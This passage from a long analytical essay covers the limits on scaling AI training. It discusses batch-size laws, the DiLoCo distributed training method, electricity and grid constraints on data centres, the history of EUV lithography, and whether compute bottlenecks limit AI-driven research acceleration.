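Epoch AI quotes the same law with 17.75 in place of 22.91. For 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, the law predicts a critical batch of roughly 28 to 36 million tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise cites a 2025 finding that the growth comes mostly from the larger token budget.

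The law may even underestimate the critical batch size. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, it predicts a critical batch of about 1 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens on that much data and found that the best loss varied by no more than about 0.004. The researchers concluded that even the largest batch was below the critical size. They used a different training method and criterion, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

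Small differences in the exponent have enormous effects on the largest efficient run:

| Assumed growth of the batch | Batch grows, for 100 times the data | Efficient up to, on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| D^0.33, the study's main assumption | 4.6× | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| D^0.47, the 302-million-parameter experiment | 8.7× | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| D^0.65, from DeepSeek's first large model | 20× | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

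The exponents here assume 20 tokens per parameter. With the fastest growth, the latency wall could move to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run that large would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider DeepSeek's exponent rather optimistic, partly because many of the models used to estimate it were trained on more than the compute-optimal amount of data.

The experiments since 2024 make the middle row more plausible than the first, and if it holds, communication won't limit training runs before electricity and chips do. But the models in those experiments had at most a few billion parameters, and the law has to hold over a far wider range than anyone has tested. Larger experiments are expensive, and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites their cost as the reason for the lack of research on a related quantity, the batch size that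 gives the best final model.

This limit is an unusually good target for basic research. Measuring the exponent more carefully would show whether the limit is near, and Merrill and colleagues' results suggest that researchers can learn something about large runs from small ones. A new optimizer that made good use of larger batches would raise the limit without new hardware. How a model's depth affects its quality also deserves study, because a wide model with fewer layers would have fewer delays per step. Epoch AI found surprisingly little research on that trade-off.

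### Exchanging results less often

Chips can also skip most of the exchanges. In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model has the same parameters after each step. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets the copies drift apart for a while:

1. Several groups of chips, called learners, start with identical copies of the model.
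2. Each learner trains on its own share of the data for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, without contacting the others.
3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the system averages these differences.
4. A second, outer optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model. It has momentum, so it moves further when successive rounds point the same way.
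5. All the learners copy the updated model and start again.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two learners move it to 1.10 and 1.06. The average change is 0.08, so plain averaging would set it to 1.08. Momentum might raise it slightly more if earlier rounds had also increased it. With H = 1 and no momentum, DiLoCo is roughly the same as ordinary training, according to *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025). A larger H reduces traffic but slows learning.

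Synchronizing only every H steps reduces the total traffic by a factor of H, but the learners still have to send the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads out this traffic by sending different parts of the model at different steps while training continues. It also compresses the updates to 4 bits per number. Together these changes reduced bandwidth use by a factor of 400 compared with ordinary data parallelism, with similar loss and test scores.

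Learners still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. A learner that breaks down can rejoin by copying the state of a working one.

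This matters because chips fail constantly in very large clusters. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Splitting the training among eight decoupled learners raised this to 88%.

### The effect on quality

Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with both methods. The ordinary version averaged 70.1% on text tests and 58.7% on image tests, while the decoupled version, with eight learners, averaged 69.8% and 58.8%. With a smaller model, the decoupled method did slightly worse than the ordinary one after 26 billion tokens and slightly better after 1.3 trillion. Compressing updates to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

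Results after fine-tuning were more mixed. The decoupled model scored lower than the ordinary one on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (18.6% against 21.4%) but higher on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). Differences this large in both directions may be mostly noise. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to performance after fine-tuning. According to Douillard and colleagues, that study's version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

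*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites experiments in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew, and in some settings beat ordinary training. But the run on a trillion tokens used only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

DiLoCo doesn't remove the latency wall by itself, because each learner still goes through every layer at every step. Developers could avoid it only by adding learners, which is much like using a larger batch and probably has a similar limit. In experiments on the smaller model, quality held steady from two to eight learners and fell slightly at sixteen. The researchers expect larger models and more data to make that drop smaller.

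### One model across distant sites

Developers who need more power than one site can supply can spread a training run over several sites with ordinary data parallelism, if they install enough fibre. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre. Epoch AI considered a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres through the main American data centres. The travel time of light would add 110 milliseconds to each exchange of gradients. With batches of 60 million tokens, a run could still reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in 300 days.

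Bandwidth is the tighter limit. With one current high-end switch per site, exchanging gradients for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about 5 seconds per step and cap the run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expects that by 2030 developers will be able to install enough switches and fibre for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

DiLoCo would greatly reduce the bandwidth needed between sites. In one simulation by Douillard and colleagues, keeping chips busy 90% of the time with a 5-billion-parameter model required 104 gigabits per second with ordinary training, 1.7 with the decoupled method, and 0.43 with 4-bit updates as well. Sending a twenty-fourth of the 16-trillion-parameter model at each step, at 4 bits instead of 8, would cut the transfer time from 5 seconds to about 0.1, and the chips could keep training during the transfer.

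Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report doing this over real distances, training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing internet connections between data centres can provide. The eight learners ran at about the same speed as they would have in one building, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. Sites can also use different generations of chips. In a test that mixed two kinds of Google processor, the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, but training continued without pauses and matched the quality of a version that waited for every learner.

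## Is the electricity shortage a scientific problem?

Developers spread training over distant sites largely because few places can supply enough electricity for a whole run. People already know how to generate far more electricity than AI needs. The usual difficulty is connecting a data centre to a power supply where and when it is needed, and doing that sooner depends mostly on equipment, permits and contracts.

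### Energy, power and connections

Energy is the amount of electricity a site uses over a period, and power is the rate at which the site uses electricity at a given moment. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), because a year has 8,760 hours. A region can have plenty of energy over the year and still run short of power on a hot evening. A data centre also needs a grid connection, meaning lines, transformers and the grid operator's permission to draw that much power there.

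Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. In 2025, the agency had projected almost the same amount for 2030, 945 TWh, in *Energy demand from AI*. Its newest projection, from November 2026, is 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

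Those amounts are small next to the growth of total electricity supply. The IEA expects world consumption to rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, or about 1,050 TWh a year, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Data centres would account for less than a tenth of that increase. The projection doesn't prove that supply will meet demand. The IEA considers faster growth unlikely in the near term because chips and power equipment are short, so its figure already accounts for delayed projects.

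485 TWh over a year is an average of about 55 GW, but the world's data centres have a capacity of 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Part of the gap exists because companies often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and then add servers gradually. The grid operator still has to plan for the full connection.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest site in early November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. Colossus 2 was second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene had 824 MW. These estimates are uncertain. Another Epoch AI list ranks Colossus 2 first at 1,246 MW, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* had Abilene at only 618 MW in late October. Cooling and other overheads typically add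 about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *introducing the frontier data centers hub*, so the largest site can draw roughly 1.3 to 1.6 gigawatts in total.

### Six gigawatts for one training run

In 2024 Epoch AI scaled up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much power a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need in 2030. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment, so the whole system needed 27 MW.

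The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute as the 27 MW run. But Epoch AI also expected better chips and 8-bit arithmetic to make training eight times as efficient, and the run to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would draw about 208 times as much power, or roughly 6 GW.

Better chips and 8-bit arithmetic reduce the energy needed to train a model, but training for longer only spreads the energy use over more time. A 216-day training run at 6 GW would use about 31 TWh, or 3% of what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

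| Factor | 2024 projection | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, relative to Llama 3.1 405B | 5,000× by 2030 | 12.5× by July 2025, with Grok 4 |
| Better chips and 8-bit arithmetic | 8× | 12× on paper, with Nvidia's Rubin |
| Length of the run | 3×, or 216 days | reportedly about two months |

Compute was ahead of the projection in 2025, which requires growth of only about fourfold a year. Efficiency is also ahead, at least by Nvidia's ratings. The projection is weakest on training length, because runs seem to have stopped getting longer.

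At Rubin's efficiency, a 216-day run would need about 3.8 GW. Doing the same work in 60 days would take almost 14 GW, roughly ten times what the largest site can draw now. A developer who can't get 14 GW could therefore train for longer. Both figures assume that the chips run at about 40% of their peak speed, as Meta's H100s did.

Companies are already asking for connections of this size. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, has requested up to 6 GW for a single campus in Arizona, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The broader supply also looks better than Epoch AI assumed in 2024, when it expected American data centres to have about 30 GW for AI in 2030, of which one training run might use 8 GW. The IEA now expects the world to add 120 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030, at least 90 GW of it for AI. The United States would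 need only a third of that 90 GW to match Epoch AI's assumption.

### Is electricity already the binding constraint?

Introducing the IEA's latest forecasts, Tom's Hardware claims that the real bottleneck is power grids, not AI chips. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, also thinks power may prove to be the binding constraint. Panorama's Italian report, *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, describes finished data centres without power while they wait for a grid connection. But in the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues judge that energy probably won't stop the growth of computing power this decade.

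The speed of construction gives the optimists some evidence, but it can't settle the question. The IEA follows 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years. This is the capacity that the buildings appear able to hold, and a finished building looks much the same from above whether or not it has an electricity connection.

The number of unused chips is a better test, because if electricity were holding back the whole industry, companies would own many chips they couldn't run. Josh You estimates that 20% to 40% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 wasn't yet running. But the world's stock of chips roughly tripled that year, so an average delay of two and a half to five and a half months between sale and use would explain the whole gap. Shipping and installation account for some of that delay, and waiting for power may account for the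 rest.

Cost also supports the optimists' view. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices, H100s cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt they draw, while a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, so a developer could pay several times the normal price for a power plant without greatly changing the total bill. The pace of construction also has a precedent, since the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

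Electricity is clearly the binding constraint for a company that has a site and chips but no power connection. For the industry as a whole, the evidence suggests that the shortage is more likely to delay growth by months than to halt it. Memory makers have also sold much of their 2027 output in advance, so growth in 2027 would be limited even if every site had power.

### Why connections take years

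A company can build a data centre in two or three years. Panorama reports that a high-voltage line or a new substation takes about twice as long, and that expansion plans for a whole grid can take 10 to 15 years. Infobae reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are waiting for grid connections worldwide. This total includes power plants and batteries as well as large consumers, and many of the projects will never go ahead. Speculative applications still slow down the serious ones, because engineers have to study how each would affect the grid.

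Power transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local ones, are also scarce. They used to arrive 6 to 12 months after a company ordered them. According to Panorama, they now take 24 to 48 months, and the largest can take five years. Engineers have understood transformers for more than a century, so the shortage comes from a lack of factories, copper and skilled workers.

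Some developers install their own gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection. By August 2026 companies were planning about 180 GW of gas power for American data centres, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), but late turbine deliveries are delaying much of it. The IEA found that only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building, and it expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to be running by 2030. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, so generating power onsite may be no faster than waiting for the grid.

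A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators in case some fail. The IEA calculates that onsite capacity has to exceed demand by 30% to 70%, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. The load from AI servers can swing by more than half of the site's rated power within a second. Turbines can't follow such changes well, so developers add batteries to smooth them out.

Permits can limit the use of equipment already in place. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* counts 89 turbines at Colossus 2, with a combined capacity of about 2.5 GW. Emissions rules will eventually allow the site to run only 1.24 GW of that capacity. Mississippi has let SpaceX run the extra turbines temporarily, but the company has promised to phase them out by July 2027.

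Data centres also face local opposition. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In Utah, lawsuits and fierce opposition have delayed a project that could eventually draw 9 GW, more than the rest of the state uses, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. Arizona's attorney general asked the county to postpone its vote on SpaceX's campus. Texas, where planned data centres would need far more power than the grid can carry, paused approvals in 2026.

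Some of this opposition comes from fear of higher electricity bills. The IEA hasn't yet found a clear link between data-centre growth and prices, but it warns that bills can rise if a utility spreads the cost of new lines over all its customers. Who pays for the lines is a political question that new science wouldn't settle.

### What research could change

The dates below are rough judgements of when each option could provide data centres with at least a gigawatt.

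| Option | First gigawatt | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that cut their load at peak times | by 2028 | contracts, grid rules, larger trials |
| Grid-enhancing technology | by 2028 | reasons for utilities to adopt it |
| Batteries for a few hours | already available | more factories |
| Enhanced geothermal | early 2030s | cheaper drilling, proof that wells last |
| Advanced fission | early to mid-2030s | licences, fuel supply, first commercial plants |
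| Computing in orbit | mid-2030s or later | cheap launches, large radiators, fast links |
| Fusion | 2040 or later | a machine that produces net electricity |

**Flexible load.** Engineers design a grid for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. A data centre that agrees to cut its load in those hours can connect before anyone builds new lines. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 GW of new load if it cut its yearly energy use by 0.25% at peak times, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The estimate leaves out limits on individual transmission lines, so the real figure is probably lower.

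Training suits this arrangement because the program can save a copy of the model, pause and resume later. Losing 22 hours a year delays a developer far less than waiting another year for a connection. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the more urgent jobs running at an acceptable speed. Grid operators will want to see this work at a site thousands of times larger. Portfolio reports that new connection rules in some places already favor flexible sites, so this option may need more legal work than research.

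**Grid-enhancing technology.** A power line's capacity depends on how hot the wire can safely get. Operators usually assume a hot day with little wind, but if sensors measure the actual conditions, operators can allow more current when the wire is cooler. The heat a current produces in a wire grows with the square of the current, so if wind doubles the rate at which the wire loses heat, the wire can carry about 1.4 times the current. Utilities can also hang new wires with a stronger, lighter core on existing towers, which can roughly double a line's capacity without a new route. Utilities can buy both technologies today, but in many places they earn more by building new lines than by increasing the capacity of old ones.

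**Storage.** Lithium-ion batteries already cover short peaks, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Research matters more for long gaps in wind and sunshine. Running a 1 GW site for four hours takes 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, and the batteries would cost $500 million at an assumed $125 per kilowatt-hour. Enough batteries for 100 hours would cost $12.5 billion, about a third of the price of the data centre. Cheaper materials such as iron could cut that cost, and a data-centre operator has signed up for a storage project with four times the capacity of the previous record. Operators will have to learn from the first large plants how well the new batteries last and how much energy they waste.

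Enhanced geothermal plants can be built in many more places than ordinary ones, which need natural reservoirs of hot water. Companies drill into hot, dry rock, crack it and pump water through the cracks. Fervo Energy ran a pilot of about 3.5 MW in Nevada in 2023, using drilling methods from the shale gas industry. It planned to open a plant in Utah in 2026 and expand it to 500 MW by 2028. The method works, but operators will need years of running plants to learn how quickly the rock cools.

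**Advanced fission.** The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* counts 45 GW of conditional deals between technology companies and developers of small reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. Under these deals, a company usually has to pay only if the reactor gets built. Panorama expects none of the reactors before the 2030s, and Google's contract with the developer Kairos is for just 500 MW by 2035. China has had a small high-temperature reactor, rated at about 200 MW, in commercial operation since 2023, which suggests that the remaining obstacles are mostly cost, licensing and fuel.

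Fusion still faces a scientific problem. In 2022 a laser laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of light. But the lasers took around 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment released only about 1% as much energy as it used. Companies have promised plants for the late 2020s and early 2030s, yet no fusion machine is known to have generated more electricity than it consumed. Even after the first plant works, a useful contribution would require dozens.

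AI chips could run on satellites, which in the right orbit get almost constant sunlight and need no grid connection or local permit. The start-up Starcloud put one Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and trained a very small language model on it. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

Heat is harder to remove in space because there is no air or water to carry it away. A surface at temperature T (in kelvin) radiates at most 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts per square metre. A realistic panel at 300 kelvin, or 27°C, radiates about 830 watts per square metre, counting both sides. One gigawatt of chips would need 1.2 square kilometres of these radiators and nearly 3 square kilometres of solar panels. At 350 kelvin the radiators could be about half that size, so chips that work well when hot would help. Google's researchers calculated that launch prices would have to fall to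 about $200 per kilogram for the cost to be comparable to that of power on the ground, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s.

### Does relief before 2030 need a discovery?

Of the additional 120 GW the IEA forecasts by 2030, enhanced geothermal might supply half a gigawatt if Fervo keeps to its schedule, advanced fission probably less, and fusion nothing. Together they come to less than 1%. Nearly all the rest has to come from gas, solar, wind, existing kinds of reactor, batteries and ordinary power lines, because a plant has to start construction within the next year or two to run in 2030.

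Flexible connections could make room for tens of gigawatts in the same period, even if the Duke estimate is double the true figure. They require some new software and a lot of testing, but no scientific discovery. A new generator wouldn't help much in the places with the longest queues unless a developer could put it on site. Even a fusion plant would need transformers and power lines, just as a gas plant does.

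Research on chips is the most likely to ease the shortage before 2030. If designers cut the energy per operation by another 10%, the 90 GW of new AI capacity could do the same work with 9 GW less power. The new kinds of power plant are likely to provide far less than that by then.

Research into electricity generation becomes more important if AI keeps growing through the 2030s. Epoch AI expects the power needs of frontier AI to grow about 2.1-fold a year until 2030. At that rate, a 6 GW requirement in 2030 would pass 100 GW in about 2034. Epoch AI thinks further expansion at that scale would take unprecedented effort. By 2035 the requirement would reach 245 GW, half of what the United States generated on average in 2023.

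## How long does a discovery take to relieve a bottleneck?

Most new kinds of power plant will come too late to help AI this decade, but some discoveries spread much faster. Developers can copy the code for a better training method once it is published and use it in their next run, while a better transistor first requires new materials, machine tools and usually a new factory.

| Finding | First demonstration | Large-scale use | Delay |
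|---|---|---|---|
| Muon optimizer | 2024 | 2025, in Kimi-K2 | under a year |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 2023, in standard AI software | about a year |
| Sparse mixture of experts in language models | 2017 | about 2024 | about 7 years |
| FinFET transistors | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1985 | 2019 | 34 years |

These examples are hand-picked successes, so they don't show how many ideas fail. They do show that software advances can be slow to relieve a bottleneck. Early mixture-of-experts models, for example, were hard to train. A new training method also helps only models that haven't finished training, whereas a faster inference method can often be used on existing models immediately.

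A public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible shows how quickly software findings can build on one another. According to a post quoted in metacriticcapital's *Recursive self-improvement*, the training time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, then hardly changed for six months.

### The history of extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chip factories print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a light-sensitive layer on the wafer. The narrowest line they can print is about

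width = k × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. The best machines using deep-ultraviolet light have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so they reach 40 nanometres with k = 0.28. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with an easier k of 0.4 and a smaller NA of 0.33, it can print lines of 16 nanometres.

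Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors hardly reflect EUV light, but by the early 1980s researchers had made mirrors that did, using dozens of alternating thin layers. The best ones now reflect about 70%, so only about 2% of the light is left after eleven reflections.

Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first EUV images in 1985, and many of the experts who heard about them the next year didn't believe the method could work. In 1990 Bell Labs used EUV to print lines about 50 nanometres wide. American national laboratories also worked on EUV until their government funding ran out. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a company that paid the laboratories about $250 million to continue. The Dutch machine maker ASML joined in 1999, and the first full prototype was running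 in 2001. EUV's backers expected factories to use it by around the mid-2000s.

ASML delivered two demonstration EUV machines to research centres in 2006 and the first pre-production machine in 2010. By then the main problem was the light source, in which a laser vaporises about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Factories needed about 250 watts of EUV light to print wafers fast enough, but early sources produced around 10. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to help pay for ASML's research, and in 2013 ASML bought the company that made the source. The source reached 250 watts in 2017. Samsung announced production with EUV in late 2018, and TSMC reached high volume in 2019. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, was its first large AI chip made with EUV.

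Volume production began 34 years after the basic idea and 18 years after the full prototype. Much of the work had to happen in order. For instance, engineers couldn't study how tin damages the mirrors at full power until they had a powerful light source. More money might have helped, but chipmakers had less reason to spend it while older methods still worked.

Hardware doesn't always take decades. Factories adopted one of those older methods, putting water between the lens and the wafer to raise the NA, about five years after engineers began to take it seriously in 2002. They could adopt it that quickly because it needed only modest changes to existing machines.

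### Does each advance take more research?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate of transistor counts divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore halved about every ten years.

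Later work disputes how general this is. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argues that economy-wide productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, so a falling growth rate doesn't necessarily mean research is getting worse. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues found that researchers at American companies were each producing more patents over time. But a patent can be worth very little, and demand for AI computing grows by multiples, so the effort needed for each doubling is a more useful measure here.

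AI algorithms may follow a similar pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and their chips about threefold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If these estimates are right, steady progress has needed rapidly growing research effort, much of it computation.

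### Why research on algorithms needs chips

A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Whether such gains carry over is a central question in the debate about how fast software alone can advance, according to Josephson's guest essay for Epoch AI. Developers find out by testing methods at several sizes, which takes a lot of compute. For example, testing 30 ideas at 1% of the final run's compute and the best five at 10% takes 80% as much compute as the final run.

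Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

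The figures for the two Chinese companies are based on their stock-market filings. OpenAI's are less reliable because Epoch AI took them from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years.

If final training runs use only about 10% of R&D computing, better experiments could matter as much as better algorithms. A company that halved its other R&D computing could make its final runs more than five times as large with the same chips. Smaller companies already have to economise, and Epoch AI argues that their shortage of compute pushes them towards risky ideas that save a lot of it. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with a compressed form of attention and a widely used method of reinforcement learning.

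### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

More thinking could reduce the need for experiments if it helps researchers choose better ones, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, and a company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

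A standard formula for research output F from compute K and labour L is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where γ is the weight on compute. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. A company then gets much more labour but no more compute:

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30× | no limit |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
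| 0.83 | 6× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |

An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed σ = 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more compute per employee. This gave an estimate of σ = 2.58, which means compute and labor substitute for each other easily.

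But models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the largest ones needed more compute. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced a company's raw compute with the number of such experiments it could run. This gave σ = −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

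The data can't show which version is right. The study has only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of its wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements. It also assumes that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, but testing the second version requires measuring that number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

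One reader of a draft pointed out that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could still run more experiments. The authors agreed that this weakens the case for a compute bottleneck, at least if experiments don't have to grow as models do. Another reader doubted the method's assumption that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips, and roughly guessed that the actual mix was off by a factor of nine.

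Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued that compute would become a severe limit only late in a software boom. Estimates of σ from the rest of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Forethought considers a cap below 10 implausible, because a huge number of excellent researchers could optimise every part of the process. It also notes that the estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital only about doubled, and that they account for more workers but not smarter ones. These are good reasons to distrust the figures from manufacturing, but the claim that progress could speed up at least tenfold rests mostly on judgement and conversations with AI researchers. Forethought gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute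 could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

At the other extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that only experiments limit research. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, an AI system that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

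An experiment would give better evidence than any of these. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

### How much does AI speed up the research?

The value of σ matters more if AI makes research labour abundant. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, that would equal 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's systems.

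AI has changed how people at these companies work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from staff using chatbots for short pieces of code to agents writing whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its coding agent. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the typical researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

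But code and spending are inputs, and it is harder to show that research itself has become faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, and it found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible because, if the shares reflect working time and the other 74% went no faster, the speed-up would be at most about 1.35-fold even if the 26% took no time.

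Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They multiply three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year, so the return is 1.
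2. **The gain in research productivity from each extra point of capability.** This is the least certain quantity.
3. **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** This is about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold (e-fold) improvement in efficiency.

The feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the leading Claude model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is less than the 15% required.

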